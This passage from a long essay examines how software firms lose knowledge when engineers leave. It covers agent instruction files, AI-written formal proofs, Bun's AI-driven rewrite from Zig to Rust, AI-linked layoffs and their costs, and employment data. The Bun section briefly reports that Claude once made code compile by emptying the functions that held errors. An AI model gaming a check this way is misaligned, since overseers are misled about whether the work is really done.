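> Receptionists sometimes cancel the wrong appointments and undo it a minute or two later, so every message waits five minutes before it goes out. We tried an "Are you sure?" box, but they closed it without reading it. A message that can't wait five minutes should be given a shorter wait instead of being sent directly.

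She and an AI agent both need the note because it explains why the code is written as it is, which alternative failed and how to change the program safely, none of which is in the code.

But people only record decisions they notice. Whoever wrote the rule about eight in the morning may have thought about it for ten seconds. Agents make many such decisions without mentioning them, as with the paused subscriptions. A team can have the agent list its choices after each task, but those choices are guesses, and listing them doesn't explain what the business needs.

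Records also go out of date. If a colleague cuts the wait to two minutes and doesn't update the note, a later reader can't tell whether the note or the code is wrong. A specification kept beside the code can go out of date in more places, because it describes everything the program should do and any change to the code can make part of it false.

### Instruction files for agents

Many teams now write a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads at the start of every session. It typically contains an overview of the repository, the commands for building and testing, and the team's conventions. Such files seem an obvious way to make up for agents' lack of memory between sessions.

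*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AGENTS.md files help coding agents. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task without a file and with one that the agent had generated. They also attempted the 138 tasks with the developers' own file.

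Instruction files written by the developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance. Files generated by agents lowered it by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, which could also be chance. The cost per task rose by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions and so explored and tested more, but this didn't make them succeed more often. Overviews of the repository, which model providers recommend, didn't help either, and a capable agent can get most of that information from the code.

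The trial provides less evidence about lost knowledge. Each task came with a detailed description, and the agents passed if their code passed the tests. If the booking program's file contains the rule that only one part of the program may send messages, but no test covers it, an agent that ignores the rule scores as well as one that obeys it. The harm appears three months later, when the receptionist cancels the wrong appointments. Gloaguen and colleagues still recommend files for unusual conventions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which discusses this trial and a smaller one, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), similarly suggests that narrow rules against a known failure may be worth their cost, because agents do follow them.

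### A team that kept everything in the repository

OpenAI has made the most ambitious attempt to put a team's knowledge into files. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that three engineers began in late August 2025 with the rule that no person would write any code. The team later grew to seven. OpenAI's Codex wrote all the code, tests and documentation. Five months after the start, the repository had about a million lines, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long.

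The team started with one big instruction file, which failed. It took up space in the agent's context window that the task needed, it marked so many things as important that none stood out, and its rules soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents. The folder holds design documents, product specifications, a list of known technical debt, and plans for larger jobs with a log of decisions. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are up to date and link to each other, and another agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code.

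The engineers treated information an agent couldn't read while it worked as if it didn't exist, so when they settled a design question in a chat, they had to add the answer to the repository. Writing these answers down would also help a person who joined after everyone else had left, and the decision logs save some of the reasons that are usually lost when an agent's session ends.

Documents alone didn't keep the code consistent. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then turned many of its preferences into rules that a program can check. For example, each part of the product may depend only on certain other parts, and code that breaks this rule gets an error message explaining how to fix it. In the booking program, a check could reject any code that sends a message without using the list. The check would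 still enforce the rule if everyone forgot the reason for it, but an engineer who wanted to change the rule would still need to know the reason.

A commentary that is also called *Harness Engineering* argues that such arrangements can make only part of developers' experience explicit, and that they should direct people's attention to where it matters most. The OpenAI account doesn't test this, because the engineers who steered the project were still there to set priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements and judge the results. To find out whether the files can replace them, someone would have to give the repository to engineers who had never worked on it. Lopopolo, whose employer sells Codex, writes that nobody yet knows whether a system written entirely by agents stays coherent over years.

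### What tests preserve

Tests record what a program must keep doing in the cases somebody thought of. A test fails when the code stops matching it, so tests don't go out of date unnoticed as documents do. They also let an engineer who doesn't understand a program edit it and see what breaks.

Tests rarely include the reasons for the rules they check. Suppose the old team left a test that no text message goes out before eight in the morning. The new engineer would know that the rule is deliberate, which she couldn't tell from the code, but she wouldn't know whether she may remove it for a practice that opens at seven. A test also covers only its own examples. Tests for a cancelled appointment and for a moved one don't show what should happen when a receptionist moves an appointment and then cancels it.

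### Proofs for 123 libraries

In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in exact terms and writes a mathematical proof that it holds in every case. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof. Few firms could afford this. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has now done such work for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into statements about the compiled programs. Roughly, the statement for a program *P* is

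for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, *P*(*x*) ends normally.

Fuzz tests can't establish this by trying every input. There are about 10²⁴¹ possible 100-byte inputs, too many to get through even at a billion tests a second.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and covers 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in the widely used library libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

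The drop from 20 person-years to a few weeks is large, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. That guarantee also assumes a particular kind of processor and a program that does one thing at a time.

People can require that a library not crash without knowing what it is for, but a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as texting patients at four in the morning. Claude went beyond showing that the code doesn't crash when it proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. The proof depended on having that standard, and the booking company has no such document for its software.

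Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the difficult part has therefore moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a verification firm, so they have an interest in this view, but it seems right. Another zlib project shows how much a specification can leave out. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that the Lean FRO's team used general-purpose AI to translate the library into the proof language Lean, and proved that

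decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

for all data *x*. This is exactly what users of a compression program care about most. But a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the equation too, and it would compress nothing.

Stating a property exactly can help recover some lost knowledge. To prove that no text goes out before eight, the new engineer has to specify whether that means eight in the practice's time zone or the patient's. Tolmach and Klaus mention a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude formalise a piece of Anthropic's own software, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs. Formalising software raises good questions, but someone still has to know the answers or find them.

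A correct proof doesn't necessarily help anyone understand what it proves. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, notes that the proof has passed its checks although no human yet understands how it works. A firm could similarly be sure that its software has a property but be unable to explain why. That would be enough while the firm still wanted the property. When a customer asks for something that conflicts with it, someone has to decide whether to give up the property.

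### Agents that explain or translate old code

An agent can describe what a program that nobody remembers does, or translate it into a language that more people know. Most measured results are for translation, because researchers can run a translation and compare it with the original, while only someone who already knows what the program does can judge an explanation.

Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language, Rocq, into another, Lean. The project took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Textbook statements are an unusually easy case, though, because each already has an exact meaning.

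Old business software is further from that ideal. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that languages such as COBOL may lack both an exact mathematical definition and tools for writing proofs. Proving things about compiled programs, as Claude did, might get around this, since a processor's instructions have a fixed meaning whatever language the programmer used. But such proofs wouldn't show which of a tax program's peculiarities the law requires and which are mistakes.

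### Bun's move to another language

The most drastic alternative to understanding old code is to replace it. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and this led to crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before a program runs, but rewriting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig would have taken a small team a year.

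Rewrites by hand also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old program keeps gaining features while the team copies it. If the old program has *F* features and gains *g* more a month, and the team rewrites *r* a month, the rewrite takes

*F* / (*r* − *g*)

months. With 90 features, a team that rewrites ten a month expects to finish in nine months. If the old program gains four a month, it takes 15. At a hundred times the speed, the new features hardly matter.

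*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Other instances of Claude worked out when the program could release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 instances translated all 1,448. One instance wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it for errors, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so that they wouldn't be inclined to agree with it.

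When the files were finished, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude divided up and fixed. The next step was to pass Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and so run the same way whatever language Bun itself uses. They make nearly 1.4 million checks on one platform. Claude used the tests and the old code to determine what the new program had to do. Sumner merged the new program once every test passed on all six platforms.

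Sumner supervised by watching the agents, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Claude once made the code compile by emptying functions that contained errors. Sumner added a rule for the reviewers instead of repairing the functions himself, much as 37signals fixes "the factory".

The AI cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks doing the job by hand would have taken three engineers who already knew the code.

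The Bun rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work. Several of these regressions came from code that looks the same in the old and new languages but behaves differently. Another came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. The Zig code set aside space for long file names in blocks of 2,048, but Claude wrote 64. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects. No test had a project that large, so the need to handle one was recorded only in the old code.

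### How Bun has fared since

Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, put the Rust version into Claude Code in June. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and few users noticed any other difference. Willison checked independently in July and found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. The Rust version also leaked much less memory. Bundling the same small project 2,000 times used 609 MB, compared with 6,745 MB in the last Zig version.

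The public release took longer. According to Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Sumner announced it for 7 July and then postponed it repeatedly. It came out on 20 August, and the release notes from Bun (2026) list more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features. In October, Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, listed another 166 fixes. These numbers are hard to interpret, since an active project with many users always has bugs to fix, but they don't suggest that the rewrite left the program beyond repair.

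Bun's code is a better test of the effects of lost knowledge now than it was in May. The translation followed the old code so closely, even keeping many of the comments, that according to Sumner anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. The people who understood the Zig version, including Sumner, were still there, so the rewrite preserved the team's theory of the program.

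Since then, agents have changed the code quickly. Piirainen, a longtime user, counted 15,800 commits by Bun's bot and 790 by Sumner in one month, and more than 5,000 open pull requests. Sumner has said that most pull requests now come from Claude prompting Claude. He also wants to make the code less like Zig and more like ordinary Rust. These changes gradually make the team's old understanding less useful, but it's too early to see the effect on maintenance.

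### Whether code is disposable

Willison (2026) quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of HashiCorp, as saying that a project like Bun can now move to almost any language in a week or two, so that even Rust is "expendable". One could extend this argument to code itself, and say that a firm needn't care that nobody understands the current version of a program if agents can always write it again. OpenAI's team already treats some outside libraries as disposable. It sometimes found it cheaper to have Codex write its own version of the part it needed than to work around a library's odd behaviour.

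Naur gave this advice in 1985 for programs whose team had gone, and it makes more sense now that code costs less to produce. A firm that has good tests, a public standard or an old program it can copy should worry less about losing the people who wrote the code. But Hashimoto's point is about the programming language, and Bun kept nearly everything else, including its behaviour, architecture and tests. Claude replaced the code but preserved what the team had learned from five years of work on it.

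Even so, some users had relied on behavior that nobody had promised them. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer's account of moving two small tools to the new version, lists four things that broke. One was a settings file with some unquoted text, which the old version accepted but the new one rejected because it follows the format strictly. All four were easy to fix, and the rewrite may not have caused them, since the release included many deliberate changes besides the new language. But they show how people can come to depend on accidental behavior in an old program.

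Programs that store data are harder to rewrite. Suppose the booking program records whether each patient wants text reminders. Until 2022, "no" was the default and meant that nobody had asked. Since then, receptionists have asked every new patient, so "no" means that the patient refused. The old code therefore checks the registration date before deciding whether to send a reminder. A line-by-line translation would copy this check. A new program written from a specification would probably omit it and still pass its tests, and thousands of patients who registered before 2022 would stop getting reminders.

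Mistakes like this are also harder to undo. A developer whose tool breaks under the new Bun can go back to the old version in a minute. If a new booking program saves wrong records for a month, the company still has those records after going back to the old program.

The usual precaution is to run both programs side by side on real work and compare the results, which agents make cheaper. Rare rules can escape even this. If a rule affects one reminder in *n*, the chance that *m* reminders include at least one such case is

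1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*m*.

If a rule affects one reminder in 10,000, a comparison of 5,000 reminders has about a 39% chance of including one that the rule affects. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 reminders. A six-month comparison may miss a rule that applies only at the end of the tax year.

When the two programs produce different results, someone has to decide which one is right. If they differ on one reminder in a thousand, the company has 200 cases a year to check for a practice group that sends 200,000. Agents can sort these into groups and trace each group to a line of the old code. The new engineer may have to phone the dentists to find out whether that line was a mistake or was written to keep a promise to a customer.

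## What happened at firms that cut engineers, and what a cut costs

Several large firms have cut staff and named AI as the reason. The cuts covered many jobs besides engineering, so the firms' later results don't clearly show what happens when engineers leave.

### Block

Block runs the payment service Square and the money app Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better", and that most companies would make similar changes within a year. Block was growing and raised its profit forecast the same day. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning (Kurtenbach, 2026).

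In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, said that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September with AI tools. Taken at face value, that gain was too small to make up for the cut. If six engineers in ten stay and each does 40% more, the team does 84% of its former work. Block was evidently counting on further gains.

Block's *Form 8-K* (May 2026) reported that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January. An agent called Builderbot made 15% of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them. If engineers left in the same proportion as other staff, the total number of changes had risen by about half.

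Part of that 2.5 may reflect who left, though. If the 40% who left had made only 10% of the changes, the average for those who stayed would be 1.5 times the January average without anyone working faster. Code changes also overstate finished work, as they did in the large studies of coding agents.

Block's quality figures are more encouraging. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Most of that improvement came before the cut, since the quarter ended only a month after it, but Block said the rate kept improving over the next two months. These are the company's own figures, and two months is too short to find out whether the remaining staff can still change parts of the system written by people who have left.

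Block found some mistakes quickly. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reports that about four people were back within weeks. One was a designer dismissed because of a "clerical error". Richard Hesse, who worked on infrastructure that Square's customers depend on, wrote that Block had laid off his entire team and that he had been ready to leave too. Block then rehired some but not all of his colleagues. If Hesse had left before then, the company might have had nobody who knew that infrastructure.

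Business has held up since then. Gross profit grew 24% in the quarter before the cut, and 27%, 25% and 22% in the next three. But this is weak evidence that the smaller teams build as well as the larger ones did, because customers were mostly paying for products that already existed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 92% rise in adjusted operating income in the third quarter almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

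The clearest gain is lower costs. *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert that relays Business Insider's reporting, puts Block's restructuring charges at $495 million through September and its expected savings at $800 million to $900 million a year. For each of the 4,000 jobs cut, that is roughly $124,000 spent and $200,000 to $225,000 saved a year, so the cut would pay for itself in about seven months if nothing goes wrong.

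In February Dorsey defended making a single large cut by saying that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". On 4 November Block told more staff that it was cutting their jobs, this time in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. The message mentioned "better tools" for routine tasks but not AI. Dorsey had told shareholders in Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that AI now helped write and review nearly all of the company's code changes, and that "depth of understanding" would become scarce.

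### Snap, Intuit and Klarna

In April, Snap cut about 1,000 jobs, 16% of its full-time staff, and closed more than 300 unfilled positions, as its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told employees in *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026). The company expected to save more than $500 million a year by the second half of 2026. This works out to about $385,000 for each of the 1,300 positions, far more than Block expects per job, so either these were expensive jobs or the target includes other savings. Spiegel said that small teams with AI tools had already improved Snap's advertising system and its paid subscription, according to Notebookcheck (2026). Meeting the savings target wouldn't confirm this, because Snap can save money by paying fewer people even if the remaining teams build less than before.

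Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May, but its chief executive denied that AI was the cause.

The best-known reversal, at the Swedish payments firm Klarna, concerns customer service, not engineering. In early 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people for that work again. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna's total workforce kept shrinking as people left and weren't replaced. Customers complain about bad answers right away, so Klarna probably learned of its mistake much sooner than a firm that has lost the knowledge behind its code would.

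### Whether AI was the reason

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a firm blames AI for cuts that it would have made anyway. Block may well be an example. Its staff grew from 3,900 at the end of 2019 to 12,500 at the end of 2022, according to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*. Dorsey has admitted that Block hired too many people during the pandemic and mistakenly built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. The company had already capped its headcount in 2023 and laid people off in 2024 and 2025. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that, three weeks before Block announced the cut of nearly half its workforce, managers were warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs in annual reviews.

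Ahuja responded to this charge by saying to "look at the data". Gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed there while the company grew to around 13,000 people. It reached $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. The rise up to 2025 suggests that Block was becoming more efficient, though its staff was already shrinking in those years. The doubling projected for 2026 comes mostly from the cut itself. Block's gross profit forecast for that year works out to $1.2 million per employee with a staff of 10,000 and $2 million with a staff of 6,000.

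Aaron Zamost, Block's former head of communications, asked whether the AI explanation was a new cover for ordinary downsizing. Futurism quotes his answer: "nobody knows the answer — not even Block itself". That seems right, because a firm with too many people and good new tools could sincerely give either reason.

The activist investor Irenic Capital Management had publicly recommended that Snap cut about 1,000 jobs before Spiegel did so, according to The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs* (2026). The match in numbers is strong evidence that investor pressure mattered. AI may also have contributed by convincing Spiegel that Snap could get by with fewer people.

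There is also broader evidence that managers are too quick to attribute layoffs to AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to say in their mass-layoff notices whether automation contributed, and in the first year hardly any said it had. In a survey of global executives published by Harvard Business Review, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% said they had made them because of AI already in use.

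Neither source is strong evidence, because both depend on what managers choose to report, and managers' incentives differ with the audience. Investors may reward a firm that credits AI, as they did at Block, but a firm gains nothing by telling a state labour department that machines replaced its workers, and may get bad publicity. Filings also leave out firms that shrink by not hiring, so Snap's 300 closed positions and most of the shrinkage at Klarna would not appear in them. The survey dates from around the turn of the year, before many firms had used the stronger agents of 2026.

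A cut in anticipation of AI is more a bet than a pretext. Managers may believe that agents will soon do the work, and the rapid improvement of agents gives them some reason to. Firms can also cut staff to pay for AI, so people can lose their jobs even if AI does none of their work. In *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ahuja predicted that the changes firms make to justify that spending will include job losses.

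Few firms have so far named AI in their layoffs. Chen and Stratton detected no change in total employment at firms that had adopted coding agents.

### Rehiring

Surveys suggest many firms regret some of their cuts. Careerminds, which sells support services for laid-off workers, surveyed about 600 human resources professionals in February 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, about a third said their firms had lost critical skills in AI-driven layoffs, and 52% had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 52% of workers in the United States and Britain have seen colleagues displaced by AI return, often asking for higher pay and more job security.

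Both figures are easy to overinterpret. Hundreds of workers may have seen the same colleague return, and a firm that rehired one person out of fifty counts as much in the Careerminds survey as one that rehired everybody. The surveys also cover all kinds of work, and engineers may be easier or harder to do without than other staff.

Rehiring soon after a cut, however, wipes out most of the saving. Block's severance was 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service. If a firm on those terms dismisses an engineer with five years' service and rehires them after six months, it saves 26 weeks' wages but pays 25 in severance. If the engineer returns on higher pay, the firm loses money.

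### What a cut saves and what it costs

A simple model shows what has to be true for a cut to pay. The yearly gain is

*G* = *W* − *A* − *D* − Δ*p* × *L*.

*W* is the wages saved, and *A* is what the firm spends on agents and extra review. *D* is how much more later changes cost because fewer people understand the code. Δ*p* is the rise in the yearly chance of a serious failure that nobody can repair in time, and *L* is what such a failure costs.

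Suppose a firm cuts its engineers from ten to four, and each costs $200,000 a year. It saves $1.2 million a year in wages. If it spends $150,000 a year on agents, it gains $1.05 million a year, before counting slower changes or failures. If the cut also made a $10 million failure 10.5 percentage points more likely each year, the expected loss would rise by $1.05 million a year and cancel the gain.

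The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What changes | Yearly gain before failures | Rise in the yearly chance of failure that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.05 million | 10.5 points |
| Agents cost $600,000 | $600,000 | 6 points |
| Later changes take 3,000 more hours | $750,000 | 7.5 points |
| Both of these | $300,000 | 3 points |
| A failure costs $50 million | $1.05 million | 2.1 points |
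| A failure costs $1 million | $1.05 million | None is large enough |

The cost of the agents is hard to predict. At the company that He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer a month by April 2026, which would be about $41,000 a year for four engineers. The $150,000 would cover nearly four times as much use, but the cost at that company had risen twentyfold in nine months. Shelagh Glaser, finance chief of the chip-design software firm Synopsys, said at a conference in October that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't". Rogelberg, who reported the remark, gives no figures for Synopsys.

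Extra review often adds no new expense, because the four remaining engineers do it in hours the firm already pays for. The same is true of slower changes. If the team makes 1,000 changes a year and each takes three hours longer, the extra 3,000 hours are worth $300,000 at $100 an hour. They also take up more than a third of the four engineers' working time, so the firm would probably notice late projects before it noticed any cost.

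Severance on Block's terms, including its $5,000 payment to each person, would cost about $607,000 for six engineers with five years' service. This would reduce the first year's gain from $1.05 million to about $443,000.

### Whether four engineers can do the work of ten

The model so far assumes that the four engineers deliver as much as the ten did, so each has to deliver 2.5 times as much. Block reported an increase of that size in code changes, but the firm needs it in finished work.

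Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an average gain in finished work of more than 12%. With a gain of 12%, four engineers do the work of about 4.5. If the missing work was worth what the firm used to pay for it, the firm loses about $1.1 million a year, slightly more than the $1.05 million it gains from the cut, so the cut would lose money even if nothing broke.

That estimate averages over many firms and over agents that are now old. METR's estimates for researchers at Anthropic all showed total output more than doubling. If output exactly doubles, the four engineers do the work of eight, the work left undone is worth $400,000, and the firm still gains $650,000 from the cut, before counting the costs of later changes and failures.

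The work that no longer gets done may also be worth less than the firm used to pay for it. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft's teams built helped, and a smaller team could drop its weakest ideas first, if it can recognise them. If the firm had hired too many people, as Dorsey says Block did, some of that work was never needed, and the firm could have saved much of the money without AI.

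### The chance that nobody knows

How much a cut raises the chance of an irreparable failure depends mainly on who stays. Suppose that *k* of the ten engineers know some critical part of the system, such as the code that charges customers' cards, and that managers pick the four who stay without regard to who knows what. The chance that none of the four knows that part is the number of ways to choose four people from those who don't know it, divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

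C(10 − *k*, 4) / C(10, 4).

If only one engineer knows a part of the software, the chance of losing that knowledge is 60%. It falls to 33% if two know it, 17% if three do and 7% if four do.

Suppose the system has three critical parts, and two engineers know each one. On average, the cut leaves one part that nobody knows. If that part has a 10% chance each year of breaking in a way that only someone who knows it can repair in time, the cut adds about 10 percentage points of risk a year. The expected cost is $1 million a year, which cancels almost all of the gain.

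Agents reduce this risk, perhaps by a lot, except where a repair depends on something nobody wrote down. If they could repair half of these failures in time, the expected cost would fall to $500,000.

Managers can remove much of the risk by choosing more carefully who stays. If the four people who stay know all three parts between them, they leave no part uncovered, although only one person may now know each part. Keeping a fifth engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is worth paying if it lowers the yearly chance of the $10 million failure by more than two percentage points. Hesse's team at Block shows what can go wrong when a large cut happens all at once.

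### Why managers may misjudge the costs

A firm that cuts engineers saves on wages within months, but its budget has no line for the cost of lost knowledge. If a project takes six weeks instead of four, the delay could have many causes, and nobody can see how long the old team would have taken.

Rare failures are even harder to learn from. If a cut adds 10.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of failure, it causes no failure in about 90% of first years. The chance of getting through three years without such a failure is 0.895³, or 72%. Most managers who make this cut will therefore conclude that it worked, even though on average it gains nothing. When a failure does happen, the manager responsible may have already left, and customers may bear part of the loss.

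The engineers could best estimate the risk, but they have an obvious interest in exaggerating it. A manager can reasonably discount their general warnings, though specific ones are easier to check. If an engineer says "Only Maria has ever changed the tax code," the manager can roughly check that in the repository's history, then confirm it by asking Maria's colleagues to explain how the code works.

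Some managers make the opposite mistake and keep engineers they no longer need, because a large team brings status or because they dread layoffs. Large teams also need more coordination, which doesn't appear in a budget. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who may need to coordinate, compared with six pairs in a team of four.

### When a small team still comes out ahead

The table of assumptions shows where cutting engineers is safest. If the worst failure would cost less than the yearly gain from the cut, as it might for an internal reporting tool, the cut saves money however likely failure becomes. A cut is also safer for a program the firm will drop in a year or two, because the program will need few changes and the added cost of making them will be small.

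A small team can still do well with a long-lived program that handles money or medical records if its members know the system and have good tests. The four engineers would then start with most of what the ten knew, and agents would mainly do their typing, searching and routine repairs. Block's falling incident rate and continued growth are consistent with this, although its managers didn't always keep the right people at first.

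A small team at OpenAI had agents write a whole product, but that team was small from the start. It had no severance to pay and had not lost colleagues whose knowledge it needed, so its success is weak evidence about what happens when a firm cuts a team from ten to four.

A firm that doubts its own estimates can shrink more slowly by not replacing engineers who leave. It gives up part of the saving for a year or two, but each departing engineer can explain their work to colleagues who are still there, and the firm finds out how much the agents can do before it has let everyone else go. This works only if the engineers the firm most needs stay, and in a hiring freeze employees decide for themselves whether to leave.

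## Software jobs, beginners and the supply of future maintainers

When a firm stops replacing engineers who leave, the number of engineers in the country doesn't necessarily fall, because other firms may hire them. The national total depends on how much agents reduce the hours of work that go into each program, and on how many more programs customers buy because programs are cheaper.

### Fewer hours per program, more programs

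The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy for each one per cent fall in price.

Suppose each engineer now produces *A* times as much finished software. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/*A* of its old level, and customers buy *A*^ε times as much. Dividing the software they buy by the output of each engineer gives the change in the number of jobs:

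*A*^ε / *A* = *A*^(ε − 1).

If productivity rises by 30%, *A* is 1.3. The number of jobs then rises by 14% if the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 12% if the elasticity is 0.5.

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs after a 5% gain | After a 30% gain | After a 100% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2% | −12% | −29% |
| 1 | no change | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +2% | +14% | +41% |

Mironov's customers have no more money for software than before, so they spend the same amount whatever the price (a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1). The same number of engineers can therefore earn a living from them.

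*A* has to measure the gain across the whole process from request to release. If an engineer types code eight times as fast but finishes only 5% more software, *A* is 1.05 and the number of jobs barely changes. Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out an average gain in finished work above 12% at the firms they studied. Even with a 12% gain, an elasticity of 0.5 or 1.5 would change the number of jobs by only about 6%.

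The formula is a simplification. If firms keep part of the saving as profit or spend it on AI, prices fall less and demand for software grows less. Customers also need time to find uses for cheaper software, but firms can stop hiring immediately, so the number of jobs may fall at first even if it later rises.

### Record employment and slower growth

The economist James Bessen reports in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026) that the United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He measured productivity by dividing the country's software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of developers. This is a much closer measure of productivity than lines of code. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while total output grew about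 9.3% a year.

If falling prices caused all of that growth in output, the elasticity would be between 1.5 and 2.3. The true figure is probably lower, because people would have bought more software over those years even at constant prices, for instance when they got smartphones.

Bessen doesn't expect demand to respond this strongly forever. Machines removed most of the labour from making cloth in the 19th century, but textile jobs still grew for over a hundred years because cheaper cloth sold so well. By the middle of the 20th century people had enough clothes that lower prices no longer increased sales much, and textile jobs declined. Software jobs could also fall if agents could work without any people, which Bessen thinks is unlikely in the near future.

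Record employment doesn't show that AI has been good for jobs, because the number of developers was already growing fast. In *AI and Coder Employment*, US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) tried to estimate how many there would have been without AI. They used the government's monthly household survey and counted everyone in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US workers. This group grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards.

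Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ programmers. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how fast programming employment would have grown if programmers had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Since November 2022, actual growth has been about 3 percentage points a year lower than this, or roughly 500,000 fewer programming jobs than expected over three years. The same test on the occupations least exposed to AI found no clear change.

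Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the people affected will have found other work and something else may have affected programmers in 2022. When they made their definition of a programmer about a quarter wider or narrower, roughly half of their results lost statistical significance, though nearly all stayed in the same direction. A separate test for turning points identified June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although the gap became large only in mid-2024.

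The shortfall is about 9% of the jobs in the group, more than the formula predicts from a 12% gain in finished work and an elasticity of 0.5. Crane and Soto think firms may have stopped hiring because they expected agents to do the work later. In that case, the lost jobs would reflect managers' forecasts more than the work agents had already taken over.

Newer official figures count jobs by industry, not by occupation. In *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), the blogger Ricardo Pallás cites Bureau of Labor Statistics data on firms that design computer systems for clients. These firms employed 2.36 million people in September 2026, 5% fewer than at their peak in March 2023 but more than before the pandemic. By Crane and Soto's count, programmers hold about 45% of the jobs in this industry, and many programmers work elsewhere, for example in banks. The industry can therefore shrink while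 the number of developers grows.

### Job advertisements and hires

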